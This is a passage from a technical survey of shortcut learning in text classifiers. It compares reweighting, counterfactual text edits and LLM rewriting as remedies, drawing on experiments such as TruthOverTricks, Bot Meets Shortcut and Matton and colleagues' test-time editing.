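Noise on the content shifts weight to the cue, and noise on the cue partly reverses this. If the content is free of noise, the cue already has no weight, so adding noise to it makes no difference. When the label causes the text instead, as in Matton and colleagues' graph, both features get some weight even without noise, unless the relationship between label and content is exact.

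A text classifier receives the words of a film review exactly as written, but Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network trained on a limited number of texts represents their content imperfectly, with much the same effect as measurement error. Tone and punctuation are easy to represent well, but a claim about a council vote is not.

The model implies that a paraphrase helps when it scrambles the cue, because this acts like adding noise to the cue. A careless paraphrase that blurs the content could strengthen the shortcut, even if it leaves the cue unchanged. Label-flipping edits have a stronger effect than noise because they set the content independently of the cue, which removes the connection between them.

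Kaushik and colleagues tested the idea by replacing words in the training texts with noise. Without noise, a linear classifier trained on about 1,700 IMDb film reviews scored 87.8% on other IMDb reviews and 79.9% on Yelp reviews of local businesses. Replacing the passages that people had identified as deciding the sentiment lowered accuracy by about 11 points on IMDb and 29 on Yelp. Replacing the rest of the text instead lowered it by about 10 points on IMDb but raised it by 1.5 on Yelp. These results fit the model, though the 1.5-point gain is small.

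The results on natural language inference supported the theoretical model less strongly. Noise outside the deciding passages lowered BERT's accuracy by 6.2 points in-distribution and by 2.3 to 5.5 points on other datasets. The drop was smaller out of distribution, as the theoretical model predicts, but accuracy still fell there. Kaushik and colleagues call their analysis speculative, and a model with two numerical features leaves out most of what a text contains.

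### Editing compared with reweighting

Reweighting can balance the data without changing the texts. Each text gets the weight P(*y*)P(*c*)/P(*y*, *c*), where *y* is its label and *c* its cue. This is how often the combination would occur if label and cue were independent, divided by how often it does occur. With two equally common labels and 95% agreement between label and cue, a text whose cue agrees with its label gets a weight of about 0.53, and a text whose cue disagrees gets a weight of 10.

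With unlimited data, this leads to the same classifier as perfect edits. With 1,000 texts, the 50 that break the link carry half of the total weight, so anything peculiar to them, such as a shared topic or a few wrong labels, strongly influences the result. These 1,000 texts are equivalent to about 190 equally weighted ones under a standard formula for the effective size of a weighted sample. At 99% agreement, the figure falls to about 40.

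Feder and colleagues show that accurate edits avoid this loss. Each original yields a text for every value of the cue, so the sampling error depends on the number of originals and not on how rare the exceptions were. They add that the edits contribute knowledge of how the cue shapes a text, rather than more data in the usual sense. This knowledge has to come from outside the labelled examples.

Rewriting differs most from reweighting when the cue and the label always coincide. If every false post is angry and every true one is calm, each text gets the same weight of 0.5, and reweighting changes nothing because there are no calm false posts to weight more heavily. An editor can still write one, but someone must first decide that tone is the cue, because nobody can tell from such data whether tone is what makes a post false.

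Inaccurate edits add error that more data does not remove. Feder and colleagues derive an upper limit on the error of a classifier trained on edited texts. One part of this limit shrinks as the number of original texts grows. Another part measures how far the edited texts differ from what the other writers would really have written, and it does not shrink when more texts are edited in the same faulty way. Reweighting avoids this error because it uses only real texts, so it should do better when there is enough data and the correlation is moderate.

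Feder and colleagues use a hospital example to show how an edit can go wrong. One nurse mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records the reading, while another rarely records it. A model that imitates the first nurse's notes may invent a high reading for a patient who never had one, because it copies part of the content as if it were style. Feder and colleagues therefore also use the patient's own records when they construct the edited notes. They then tested the approach at hospitals outside the training data.

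They measured the effect of poor edits in a simulation that used artificial data points instead of texts, so the perfect edit was known. They made each edit move the cue only part of the way to its new value. When the correlation was strong, training on these edits beat reweighting and the other alternatives, even when the edits moved the cue only about a fifth of the way on average. However, the simulated errors did not change the content. A language model that invents a blood pressure reading makes a more harmful kind of mistake, so the result may be too favourable to edited text.

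### Cues that affect the label

All of this assumes that the cue has no bearing on the label. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) distinguishes two ideas of what makes a correlation spurious. On one view, any correlation between a single feature and the label is suspect, so "excellent" would have to appear as often in negative reviews as in positive ones. On the other, a correlation is spurious only if it has no direct causal explanation, so the correlations of "excellent" and "not" with the label would not be spurious.

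In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) sort cues by two probabilities. For a given cue and label, the probability of necessity is the chance that a text with both would lose the label if the cue were replaced. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the cue to a text with a different label would give it that label. A director's name in a film review scores low on both. The word "not" has high necessity and low sufficiency, because removing it often changes the label, but its presence alone doesn't determine the label.

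Their artificial task shows why counting is not enough for cues like "not". Each input is a row of ten numbers, and the label is 1 if exactly one of these is true: the first two numbers match, or the number 2 appears somewhere. In balanced data, the presence of a 2 is uncorrelated with the label, so λ is zero. Yet removing the 2 always changes the correct label, so an edit that flipped this cue but kept the old label would mislabel every copy.

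Joshi and colleagues found a similar difference in natural language inference. They balanced the labels in the training data, trained RoBERTa only on sentence pairs that shared most of their words, and tested it on pairs that shared few. It did poorly, especially when the second sentence did follow from the first. When the groups differed only in a planted "!!", accuracy was nearly the same for both. Word overlap is partly a matter of content, and pairs that share few words require different skills from pairs that share most. Balancing the labels removes the correlation but does not teach those skills. For example, matching "the whole week" with "the entire week" requires knowing synonyms, while concluding that someone in northern Canada lives in a cold place requires knowledge of the world.

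Necessary cues also make tests harder to interpret. To keep a cue and change the label, a test's designers must change something else, and that change may itself make the examples harder to classify. RoBERTa, for example, scored 93.6% on pairs from the ordinary test data in which the sentences shared many words but the second did not follow from the first. It scored 56.2% on pairs of the same kind in a purpose-built test set. That set contains constructions that are rare in training, such as passive sentences, so part of the lower score may reflect unfamiliar grammar rather than reliance on a shortcut.

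Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define precisely what it means to ignore a cue. A classifier is counterfactually invariant if its prediction for a text would stay the same whatever value the cue took, with everything the cue does not affect held fixed. They prove that such classifiers transfer well when only the non-causal link between cue and label changes, under conditions that depend on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label. They also prove that invariance is not always optimal, because it rules out using any part of the text that the cue influences, including parts that would improve predictions in every setting.

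Their example is a classifier that predicts how many readers will find a product review helpful. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. The detail is useful on any website, but it depends on the reviewer's sentiment, so an invariant classifier cannot use it. A rewrite that made every review neutral and equally detailed would remove the same information.

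Veitch and colleagues enforce invariance with a training penalty instead of rewriting, and the right penalty depends on the causal direction. If the label causes the text, predictions should be independent of the cue within each class. If the text causes the label and a common cause links the cue to the label, predictions should be independent of the cue overall. On product reviews where the label caused the text, the wrong penalty made the classifier more sensitive to changes in sentiment. The matching penalties improved accuracy under distribution shift but lowered it somewhat on data like the training set, much as the calculation of this trade-off predicts.

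Applying the within-class penalty to negation in natural language inference sharply raised accuracy on the combination of label and negation with the lowest accuracy, with little loss overall. This is compatible with the finding that "not" is necessary, because the penalty only discourages differences between predictions with and without negation among pairs that have the same label. A classifier can satisfy it and still use the word "not", which would be impossible if the word were deleted from every text.

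Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, propose matching each cue's influence on the classifier to its true effect on the label, instead of removing that influence entirely. They use film reviews that contain a rating such as "8/10". A high rating can mislead a classifier when the rest of the review is scathing, but it is good evidence when the rest is ambiguous. The rating's true effect is the average change in the correct label when the rating changes and the rest of the text stays the same.

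A simple way to estimate the rating's effect is to train a classifier, switch the rating on and off in each review, and average the change in the classifier's prediction. This estimate inherits the classifier's shortcut and tends to be too high. Bansal and Sharma correct it using the classifier's errors on real labels, giving most weight to texts where the cue is unexpected, such as a comment that contains "kill" but is otherwise peaceful. In a test with a known effect of 50 points, where the cue seldom went against the rest of the text, the simple estimate for BERT was off by 17 points and the corrected one by 1.5. For the film ratings, whose true effect is unknown, the correction lowered the estimate from 72 points to 53.

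They then add a copy of each text with the cue changed. The larger the estimated effect, the more likely the copy is to get the opposite label. If the effect is zero, every copy keeps its original label, as in ordinary cue-flipping. The table gives BERT's accuracy on the film reviews in per cent. The last column is the average over all four combinations of rating and sentiment.

| Training | All reviews | Negative review, high rating | Positive review, low rating | Average of groups |
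|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0 | 5.8 | 20.8 | 56.3 |
| Rating deleted | 78.7 | 79.4 | 69.3 | 76.8 |
| Rating changed, label kept | 89.3 | 33.3 | 46.8 | 68.0 |
| Rating changed, label set by estimated effect | 89.4 | 15.3 | 43.3 | 63.4 |

Deleting the rating comes close to the worked example of lost accuracy. The rating alone predicts the sentiment 90% of the time, and the rest of the review predicts it 79% of the time. Without the rating, accuracy falls by about 10 points overall but rises by 49 to 74 points on reviews where the usual link between rating and sentiment does not hold.

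The case for using the estimated effect is weaker. It gave almost the same overall accuracy as keeping the label and did worse on the reviews that break the link. Deleting the rating did better on these reviews than both of Bansal and Sharma's versions, as did two methods that rebalance the training, although Bansal and Sharma describe their versions as having the highest group average. Their idea had more support on artificial data in which the cue really did change the label by 50 points. Deleting the cue there lowered overall accuracy by 5 points, while using the estimated effect barely lowered it. Using the estimated effect was still only 0.6 points ahead of copies that kept their labels.

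In theory, the copies that kept their labels should have removed the shortcut completely, but BERT still misclassified two thirds of the negative reviews with a high rating. One possible reason is that the method gives the copies an adjustable weight in training. If each copy counted a tenth as much as an original, λ in the example with angry posts would fall only from 2.94 to 1.88.

An estimated effect also reflects the judgement of the people who labelled the data. In online comments labelled for toxicity, Bansal and Sharma estimated that the word "gay" raised the chance of a "toxic" label by 22 percentage points and "black" by 13, while "guys" had almost no effect. They take this as a possible sign of annotator bias. A classifier trained to match those effects would reproduce the bias, so they would set the effect of such words to zero.

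## Experiments that plant a cue and then reverse it

In real posts, an angry tone may correlate with topic, writer or period as well as with the label. Experimenters can largely rule out these other correlations by adding the tone to the posts themselves. If a classifier then fails on a test set that pairs the tone with the opposite label, the planted tone is the likely reason. Repeating the experiment with rewritten texts measures how much accuracy the rewriting recovers.

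Wan and colleagues ran a wide-ranging experiment of this kind. Their benchmark, TruthOverTricks, tests detectors of false news and rumours, and their remedy is the Shortcut Mitigation Framework (SMF). SMF uses a language model to paraphrase, summarise or neutralise every training text, then does the same to every text the trained detector classifies.

### How TruthOverTricks works

The tests use 16 datasets. Fourteen already existed, including AntiVax and Pheme. Wan and colleagues built the other two, NQ-Misinfo and Streaming-Misinfo, from questions with known answers. They used Llama 3 to generate a plausible wrong answer to each question, then applied fixed rules to turn the question and either the correct or the wrong answer into a sentence, such as one giving the date when someone was last on the moon. True and false sentences therefore differ mainly in the answer.

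These two collections contain few cues for a detector to learn. DeBERTa scored 66.0% and 61.5% on them, and BERT scored 58.5% and 54.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. To do better, a detector would have to know the facts, and rewriting the sentences can't supply that knowledge.

The experiments tested seven detectors. Two openly available language models, Llama 3 and Mistral, classified each text as true or false without training on the collections. BERT and DeBERTa, kept fixed after pretraining, turned each text into a list of numbers, and a small network learned to predict the labels from those numbers. The other three detectors came from work on reducing bias. CMTR works partly from summaries, DISC represents a text as a graph, and CATCH is designed to separate the causes of a label from features of the platform.

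Each collection contributes at most 1,000 texts, a fifth of which are used for testing. Wan and colleagues ran each experiment five times and reported the best result, which makes the scores somewhat too high.

The first experiments tested four cues that the texts already had: sentiment, subjective or neutral style, topic, and perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a language model finds a text. In 47 of the 64 combinations of cue and collection, DeBERTa did worse after training on texts with a reversed link between cue and label than after training on a random sample of the same size. But sorting by cue and label left test sets of only 2 to 92 texts. For style in COCO, a collection of tweets about COVID-19 conspiracy theories, accuracy rose from 50% to 100% because DeBERTa got two tweets right instead of one.

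Planting the cues avoids this shortage. Llama 3 rewrote every text in a positive and a negative tone, in a formal and an informal style, and with simple and complex words. It also wrote versions in the role of a young or elderly person and of a man or a woman. In one run, for example, a detector trained on positive versions of the false texts and negative versions of the true ones, and was tested on the opposite pairing. Another run swapped the training and test pairings, and the reported score is the average of the two runs. Since any text can appear in either version, its topic can't make one tone more likely.

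Another cue was the instruction that Llama 3 had followed, which was to paraphrase the text, make it more convincing, or write a news item based on it. Each instruction left its own marks on the text, although none specified a cue. In training, for example, the false texts might all be paraphrases and the true ones all news items.

In these runs, the planted cue always matches the label in training, so a detector that learns only the cue fits its training data perfectly, and there are no exceptions for reweighting to upweight.

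### What the planted cues did

BERT's average accuracy across the 16 collections fell from 78.1% on the original texts to between 7.0% and 17.3% when the cue was sentiment, tone, word choice or type of instruction. The three detectors designed to reduce bias fell from 77–78% to between 6.8% and 22.9%. CMTR's own summaries did little to protect it from planted sentiment, which lowered its accuracy to 10.7%.

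A detector can score this far below 50% only if it systematically follows the cue. Wan and colleagues confirmed this for sentiment in another way. They took detectors trained on true and false texts with planted sentiment and used them to classify ordinary sentences as positive or negative. Accuracy rose by up to 26.7%, although the detectors had never seen a label for this task. On AntiVax, DeBERTa's score on the reversed test also got worse as training went on.

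The averages hide large differences between collections. With planted sentiment, DeBERTa scored 74.2% on one of the Kaggle collections and 2.5% on NQ-Misinfo. Strong content does not seem to explain the higher Kaggle score. Before the planting, DeBERTa had scored 99.0% on both that collection and FakeNews, yet planted sentiment reduced its FakeNews score to 15.6%, and a planted formal or informal tone reduced its Kaggle score to 11.2%.

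Llama 3 and Mistral lost little accuracy, at most 6.2 points. Wan and colleagues conclude that language models rely less on superficial correlations, and give this as a reason to use them for the rewriting. The comparison doesn't support a conclusion this strong, because neither model was trained on texts with the planted link and so had no chance to learn it. Both also had less accuracy to lose, since they scored only 58.8% and 53.9% on the original texts.

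### What SMF recovered

The table gives DeBERTa's average accuracy on the reversed tests, in per cent. Without any planted cue it scored 80.2%.

| Planted cue | No SMF | Paraphrase | Summary | Neutral rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of instruction | 11.2 | 30.2 | 36.2 | 21.3 |
| Sentiment | 19.2 | 22.7 | 45.4 | 44.0 |
| Formal or informal tone | 6.7 | 52.5 | 48.6 | 50.6 |
| Simple or complex words | 6.4 | 56.9 | 33.6 | 41.5 |
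| Author's age | 74.6 | 71.9 | 69.5 | 72.2 |
| Author's gender | 74.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 | 72.8 |

Paraphrasing worked best against word-choice cues and did little against sentiment cues, as expected, since it changes the wording but keeps the sentiment. All five trainable detectors showed both patterns.

Summaries worked better than the neutral rewrite even when the cue was sentiment, which the neutral rewrite targets. The difference was 1.4 points for DeBERTa and up to 5.1 points for the other detectors. Brevity alone may not explain this, since the instruction for summaries also ruled out sentiment.

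The neutral rewrite was surprisingly good at removing cues it did not target. It is meant only to make a text emotionally neutral, yet it raised DeBERTa from 6.7% to 50.6% on formal and informal tone. This is probably because a language model can't neutralise the emotion in a text without rewording it, and the model's own style then hides part of the difference between the formal and informal versions. If so, some of the benefit of attribute normalisation comes from the rewriting itself.

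Wan and colleagues report gains of up to 838%, the largest being for DISC on word choice, where paraphrasing raised its score from 6.8% to 63.9%. The gain is large, but expressing it as a percentage of such a low starting score exaggerates it, and 63.9% is still well below the 78.4% that DISC scored on the original texts. Excluding age and gender, the results for SMF cover 60 combinations of four cues, five detectors and three rewriting methods. Average accuracy stayed below 50% in 37 of them, which is worse than guessing.

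The simple model of a classifier that follows the cue on a share *q* of texts can be used to estimate roughly how much of the shortcut remained. If DeBERTa could classify by content with 80.2% accuracy, a score of 6.4% means that it followed word choice on 92% of texts, and 56.9% after paraphrasing means that it still did so on 29%. When the cue was sentiment, it still followed the cue on 43% of texts with the best variant. These shares are too high if the training or the rewriting made DeBERTa worse at classifying by content, which is quite possible. Cues in the original texts may also have contributed to the 80.2%, in which case even a rewrite that removed every cue and kept all the content wouldn't restore that score.

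Summaries had the highest average across the four strong cues for every detector. Their lead over paraphrases ranged from 0.4 points for DeBERTa to 5.8 for CATCH, and it depends on weighting the four cues equally. If the data contained only a word-choice cue, DeBERTa would score more than 20 points lower with summaries than with paraphrases.

### The cost when there is little to repair

Age and gender were weak cues. Llama 3 hardly changed how a text read when it wrote as an elderly person or a woman, and human judges couldn't tell the versions apart. DeBERTa lost about 6 points on these reversed tests. SMF lowered accuracy further, by about 1% to 7% in relative terms across the detectors. The largest drop was 5.1 points, when DeBERTa classified summaries of texts with age as the planted cue.

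Wan and colleagues suggest that when there is no shortcut to remove, the rewriting may subtly change whether a text is true. It may also lose details that would have helped the detector. The same damage presumably occurs when the cue is strong, but the gain from removing the shortcut hides it.

This is the closest estimate in the paper's main results of how much SMF harms performance on ordinary texts, since those results all concern texts with a planted cue. The estimate is rough because Llama 3 had already rewritten these texts before SMF rewrote them again.

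The choice of rewriting model matters too. The description of SMF doesn't name the large language model that does the rewriting. If it was again Llama 3, the same model added the formal or informal tone and then removed it. A model may be better at removing a tone it added than at changing the many kinds of formality in human-written texts.

### Rewriting twice

Since each variant removes some cues better than others, Wan and colleagues also combined the neutral rewrite with the summary. They tested DeBERTa on AntiVax, where it had scored 93.0% on the original tweets. The table shows its accuracy (%) on the reversed tests.

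| Planted cue | No SMF | Neutral | Summary | Neutral, then summary | Summary, then neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of instruction | 11.2 | 23.2 | 31.8 | 34.2 | 33.1 |
| Sentiment | 20.0 | 44.8 | 58.0 | 69.2 | 66.8 |
| Tone | 5.0 | 73.0 | 70.8 | 76.8 | 79.0 |
| Word choice | 7.5 | 62.0 | 57.2 | 76.0 | 74.2 |

Both combinations beat either variant alone on every cue. The gain over the better single variant was 11.2 points for sentiment and 14.0 for word choice, but only 2.4 for the type of instruction. The order made a difference of at most 2.4 points, and neither order was consistently better. With about 200 test tweets, differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

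The experiment can't show why two rewrites helped. The neutral rewrite and the summary may remove different traces of a cue, as Wan and colleagues suppose, or any second pass through a language model may weaken the cue further. Summarising each tweet twice would have helped to separate these explanations. A second rewrite also gives the model another chance to change a claim, and it doubles the work needed for every new text.

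### Flipping cues in the posts of social bots

Zheng, Wan and colleagues (2025) gave up some of this control in *Bot Meets Shortcut* to keep the texts natural. Two of them had also worked on TruthOverTricks. The task was to tell social bots, accounts run by software that imitates people, from human Twitter users by their posts. The cues were the posts' sentiment, emotion and topic, and the human values they express.

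Zheng and colleagues selected accounts that already had the cue instead of writing it into the posts. For example, the training set might contain only cheerful bots and angry humans, and the reversed test set only angry bots and cheerful humans. In another test, which they call the standard test, the cue was unrelated to the label.

The experiments used three existing datasets, Cresci-2015, Cresci-2017 and Twibot-20. A fixed RoBERTa model turned the posts into numbers, which a small network then classified. When trained on balanced data, the network scored about the same on the reversed and balanced tests, so the accounts in the reversed test weren't inherently harder to classify.

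The damage from training on the planted link depended heavily on the collection. With sentiment as the cue, accuracy on the reversed test fell from 94.5% to 56.5% on Cresci-2015, from 88.4% to 28.7% on Cresci-2017 and from 68.2% to 5.1% on Twibot-20. If the cue agrees with the label in half of the balanced test, the gap between the balanced and reversed scores is half of *q*, the share of accounts on which the classifier followed sentiment. This gives a *q* of about 43%, 68% and 94% for the three collections, respectively. The classifier relied on the cue most on Twibot-20, where it was already worst at recognising bots, as the theory of ideal learners would predict.

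To repair the data, Zheng and colleagues had a DeepSeek language model flip the cue in the training posts while changing as few words as possible. The prompt stated whether the account was a bot or a human and told the model to preserve the signs of that. This may protect the content, but it also makes the model more likely to exaggerate those signs. The detector classified new posts without rewriting them, so unlike SMF, the method adds no work during classification.

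They used the flipped posts at three levels. At the text level, each account had five posts, and for each post they could keep the original or use the flipped version. Of the 32 possible combinations, they chose the one with the lowest bias score:

bias = |e^(share of positive posts) − e^(share of negative posts)| / e^(share of other posts)

An account with five negative posts has a bias of 1.72. Replacing two of them with positive versions lowers the bias to 0.33. If one of the remaining three becomes neutral when rewritten, using that version as well brings the bias to zero, and the account no longer has a dominant mood.

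At the dataset level, half of the accounts in each class kept their original posts and the other half got flipped ones. This is similar to how Hall Maudslay and colleagues randomly swapped gender words. If the language model couldn't flip an account's posts properly, that account got a mixture of original and flipped posts.

At the model level, Zheng and colleagues retrained RoBERTa on more than 200,000 pairs of an original post and its flipped version. One part of the training objective made RoBERTa's representations of the two posts in a pair more alike than those of unrelated posts, so that the flipped cue mattered less. Another part kept the similarities between different posts close to their original values, which should prevent RoBERTa from losing other information about the texts.

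The table gives RoBERTa's percentage accuracy for two of the four cues. The first number in each cell is for the reversed test and the second for the balanced one.

| Cue and collection | Balanced training | Planted link | Text level | Dataset level | Model level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Cresci-2015 | 94.5 / 95.5 | 56.5 / 78.0 | 84.0 / 91.0 | 83.5 / 91.2 | 86.4 / 90.7 |
| Sentiment, Cresci-2017 | 88.4 / 90.0 | 28.7 / 62.5 | 59.7 / 75.7 | 66.7 / 79.4 | 69.0 / 83.6 |
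| Sentiment, Twibot-20 | 68.2 / 68.5 | 5.1 / 52.3 | 22.9 / 55.9 | 28.8 / 57.1 | 41.5 / 58.0 |
| Topic, Cresci-2015 | 98.5 / 97.3 | 94.1 / 96.2 | 97.9 / 97.2 | 99.2 / 96.2 | 95.4 / 95.3 |
| Topic, Cresci-2017 | 89.4 / 88.5 | 58.7 / 75.7 | 78.0 / 83.3 | 80.7 / 80.7 | 83.9 / 86.7 |
| Topic, Twibot-20 | 66.3 / 68.4 | 16.4 / 53.5 | 29.6 / 57.7 | 60.7 / 56.7 | 52.2 / 63.5 |

The gains are smaller on the balanced test. For sentiment on Twibot-20, retraining RoBERTa raised the reversed score from 5.1% to 41.5%, a relative increase of 715%, while the balanced score rose from 52.3% to 58.0%. A detector would gain those 5.7 points on posts where sentiment carried no information.

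Zheng and colleagues report that performance approaches or matches that of balanced training in most cases. This is a fair description of the results on Cresci-2015 but not on Twibot-20, where the best reversed score remained below 50% for three of the four cues. The reversed score for emotion also fell well short on Cresci-2017, rising from 55.5% to at most 67.0%, compared with 96.3% after balanced training.

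Some repairs lowered scores. When values were the cue on Cresci-2015, the text-level method raised the score on the reversed test from 65.9% to 76.2%, but the dataset-level and model-level methods lowered it to 63.3% and 61.5%. All three did better in every reversed test than an existing debiasing method that works on graphs of each sentence's meaning. That method raised RoBERTa's scores in six of the twelve tests and lowered them in the other six.

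Because the posts are real, other features may differ along with the selected cue. Accounts that post about sport may use different phrases and link to different sites than accounts that post about daily life, and the classifier could have learned any of these differences. But DeepSeek changed few words, so the recovery after flipping sentiment suggests that RoBERTa had relied at least partly on emotional wording.

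The shortcut also made the classifier far too confident. In one example from Zheng and colleagues, nearly 95% of its predictions on a reversed test had a confidence above 90%, although almost all of them were wrong. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and the share of correct answers, was 0.92 out of 1. Checking only the low-confidence predictions by hand would have missed most of the mistakes.

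### Editing only at test time

Matton and colleagues left a trained model unchanged and edited only the texts it had to classify. They used two tasks and six language models from the Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters.

In the first task, the model judged whether a solution to a mathematics problem was correct. The cue was a sentence at the end saying that the user thought the solution was correct, thought it was incorrect, or was unsure. In the second task, the model read a short biography and decided whether the person was an attorney or a paralegal. The cue was the person's gender.

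In the training data, 95% of the incorrect solutions came with the opinion that they were incorrect, compared with 5% of the correct ones. In the training biographies, 95% of the attorneys were men and 95% of the paralegals were women. The reversed tests swapped these percentages between the labels and contained 2,600 solutions and 582 biographies.

Matton and colleagues compared two methods: averaging over edited versions of each text, one for each value of the cue, and training the same models on balanced data. The training method requires labelled examples and access to the model's weights. In the biographies, Claude Opus changed names, pronouns and other signs of gender, and Claude Sonnet checked the edits. In the solutions, a simple rule replaced the opinion sentence, so those edits were exact.

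The main measure is the AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen correct solution a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing scores 0.5, a perfect ranking scores 1, and a perfectly reversed ranking scores 0. The table shows the average AUROC over the six models when training covered only the answers, not the wording of the texts.

| Task | Method | Reversed link | No link | Same link as in training |
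|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions | No edits | 0.077 | 0.583 | 0.964 |
| Solutions | Average over edits | 0.676 | 0.676 | 0.676 |
| Solutions | Balanced training | 0.791 | 0.788 | 0.786 |
| Biographies | No edits | 0.378 | 0.793 | 0.992 |
| Biographies | Average over edits | 0.945 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| Biographies | Balanced training | 0.945 | 0.950 | 0.956 |

On the reversed test, the edits worked as well as balanced training for the biographies but much less well for the solutions. The last column shows how much performance drops when a classifier ignores a cue that still works. If the users' opinions were as reliable in new data as in training, averaging over edits would lower the AUROC for solutions from 0.964 to 0.676. The drop is much smaller for the biographies because their descriptions of a person's work are good evidence of the occupation.

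When the training data had no link between cue and label, averaging over edits hardly changed the AUROC, which stayed at 0.783 for the solutions and rose from 0.950 to 0.951 for the biographies. This is better than SMF's result on age and gender, although the two measures aren't directly comparable. A language model has far fewer chances to damage the content when it changes a pronoun or one sentence than when it rewrites a whole text.

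### Why a neutral edit can rank well and still mislead

Matton and colleagues tried the obvious way to remove an opinion, which is to set every text to "unsure", and also tried deleting the opinion sentence. These are the results for the solutions on the reversed test, again with training only on the answers.

| Text shown to the model | AUROC | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| As received | 0.077 | 6.4% | 0.893 |
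| Opinion set to "unsure" | 0.673 | 51.3% | 0.451 |
| Opinion deleted | 0.662 | 53.0% | 0.369 |
| Average over the three opinions | 0.676 | 52.1% | 0.155 |
| As received, after balanced training | 0.791 | 71.5% | 0.066 |

Setting the opinion to "unsure" ranks the solutions almost as well as averaging does, but half of the resulting labels are wrong. This is because "unsure", though neutral in meaning, was associated with correct solutions in training. It came with 47.5% of the correct solutions and 2.5% of the incorrect ones, so an ideal learner that saw it would multiply the odds of a correct solution by 19.

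The solutions stay in the same order, as posts do when all of them are rewritten in an angry tone, so the AUROC doesn't fall, but the scores are all too high. A solution whose content makes it only 10% likely to be correct gets a score of 0.68. The model would label a solution incorrect only if its content made it less than 5% likely to be correct, so it would label nearly all solutions correct. Half of the solutions in the test were correct, which fits the accuracy of 51.3%.

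Deleting the sentence causes a different problem. Every solution the model saw in training came with an opinion, so the training data doesn't determine how it should treat a solution without one.

Averaging lowers the calibration error but doesn't remove the bias. Two of the three opinions, "correct" and "unsure", raise an ideal learner's score by the same amount, and only "incorrect" lowers it. By the same calculation, the average stays above 0.5 unless the content makes a solution less than about 13% likely to be correct. A higher cut-off would give more accurate labels, but choosing one requires labelled texts or a good estimate of how many solutions are correct.

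Neutral edits did better on the biographies, where they gave slightly better calibration than the averaging that Matton and colleagues prefer. Replacing gendered pronouns with "they" and first names with initials gave an AUROC of 0.942 and a calibration error of 0.117, compared with 0.945 and 0.151 for averaging over a male and a female version.

Matton and colleagues also tried giving more weight to versions whose text the model rated as more probable. This worked when the model had been trained on the wording of the texts as well as the answers. Accuracy on the solutions rose from 51.9% with equal weights to 61.9%, compared with 57.1% for balanced training. They suggest that the weights themselves contain information about the label, because a model trained on the planted link assigns a higher probability to a correct solution when it appears next to a favourable opinion.

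The same weights lowered the AUROC for biographies from 0.945 to 0.814 when the model had been trained only on the answers. Such training doesn't train it to associate particular opinions or genders with particular texts. Matton and colleagues therefore devised three checks, which need no labels, for deciding when to trust the weights. These checks led to equal weights for every model trained only on the answers.

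Editing every text isn't always necessary. One alternative is to show the model ten biographies that contain nothing about the person's work, each in a male and a female version, and use its predictions on them to correct later predictions for each gender. On the reversed test, this gave an AUROC of 0.890 after training on the answers alone and 0.933 after training on whole texts, where the best editing method scored 0.930. The same kind of correction failed on the solutions, where it scored 0.430 and 0.111.

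Models with no training on either task already had a shortcut, as they tended to agree with whatever opinion the user had given. They therefore scored 0.113 on the reversed test for solutions, and averaging over the opinions raised this to 0.609. This is another reason to doubt that the results for Llama 3 and Mistral in TruthOverTricks mean language models are generally robust to shortcuts. A model with no task training can ignore an arbitrary link between formality and truth and still defer to a user.

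### From planted cues to cues in the wild

AntiVax allows an unusually direct comparison between a planted cue and a natural one. When the label was tied to the tweets' existing tone, DeBERTa lost only about 6 points. When it was tied to sentiment that Llama 3 had written into the tweets, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 20.0%. In both cases the cue and the label coincided throughout training. The planted version had more training texts, but its cue was also much more obvious. In one example from another collection, Llama 3 turned a remark about a shark on a motorway into an outburst that called it "absolutely disgusting". A rewrite's success in removing such phrases is weak evidence that it can also remove irony or a slightly weary tone.

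Complete reversals are also rare. Wan and colleagues call theirs "an extreme situation" and found that accuracy on AntiVax rose steeply as more training texts had the same pairing as the test texts. Matton and colleagues also tried a weaker link, in which 75% of attorneys were men and 75% of paralegals were women. On the reversed test, averaging over edits raised the AUROC from 0.837 with unedited biographies to 0.886. With the 95% link, the same method had raised it from 0.378 to 0.945.

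A planted cue is also easy to separate from the content, because the experimenter added it to a finished text. In ordinary posts, angry people may make different claims from calm people, so an editor can't change only the anger without deciding what counts as part of it. The tests can leave out such difficult cases. Matton and colleagues included a paralegal's biography in the test only if their editor could turn it into a man's, a woman's and a neutral one. The same editing process had produced many of the biographies that set up the link between gender and occupation. Someone running a real classifier has to deal with every text, including those the editor can't handle.

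Above all, the experimenter knows which cue to look for. This matters because the best remedy depends on the cue. In the SMF results, paraphrasing worked best against word choice and worst against sentiment. These results would not show which remedy to choose for a corpus like the one Verma examined, where a whole house style went with the label. Wan and colleagues also trained DeBERTa on one collection and tested it on others, where topics, sources and styles all changed together, and its accuracy dropped sharply. They evaluated SMF on planted cues, so it is unclear how much of that drop it would recover.

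## Experiments with training texts edited by people

Planting a cue tests a remedy against a cue that the experimenter already knows. In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) tried to also cover cues that nobody had noticed. They had people edit texts only as much as needed to flip the label, so that such cues would appear with more than one label. Much of the later work with machine-made edits grew out of this experiment and the dispute that followed it.

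### How the workers edited the texts

Kaushik and colleagues hired workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Two workers separately revised each IMDb film review so that it fitted the opposite label, stayed coherent and contained no unnecessary changes. The researchers read every revision, rejected about 2%, and randomly kept one per review. This left 1,707 pairs of reviews for training.

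Editors reversed the sentiment of reviews in many ways. One changed "worst" to "wildest" and a rating of three stars to eight. Others put praise in sarcastic quotation marks, or wrote that a fantastic setting was "supposed to be" fantastic. Two editors of the same review rarely made the same changes. Of all the places that either editor changed, both changed only about 26%. The overlap was 42% in the shortest reviews and 16% in the longest.

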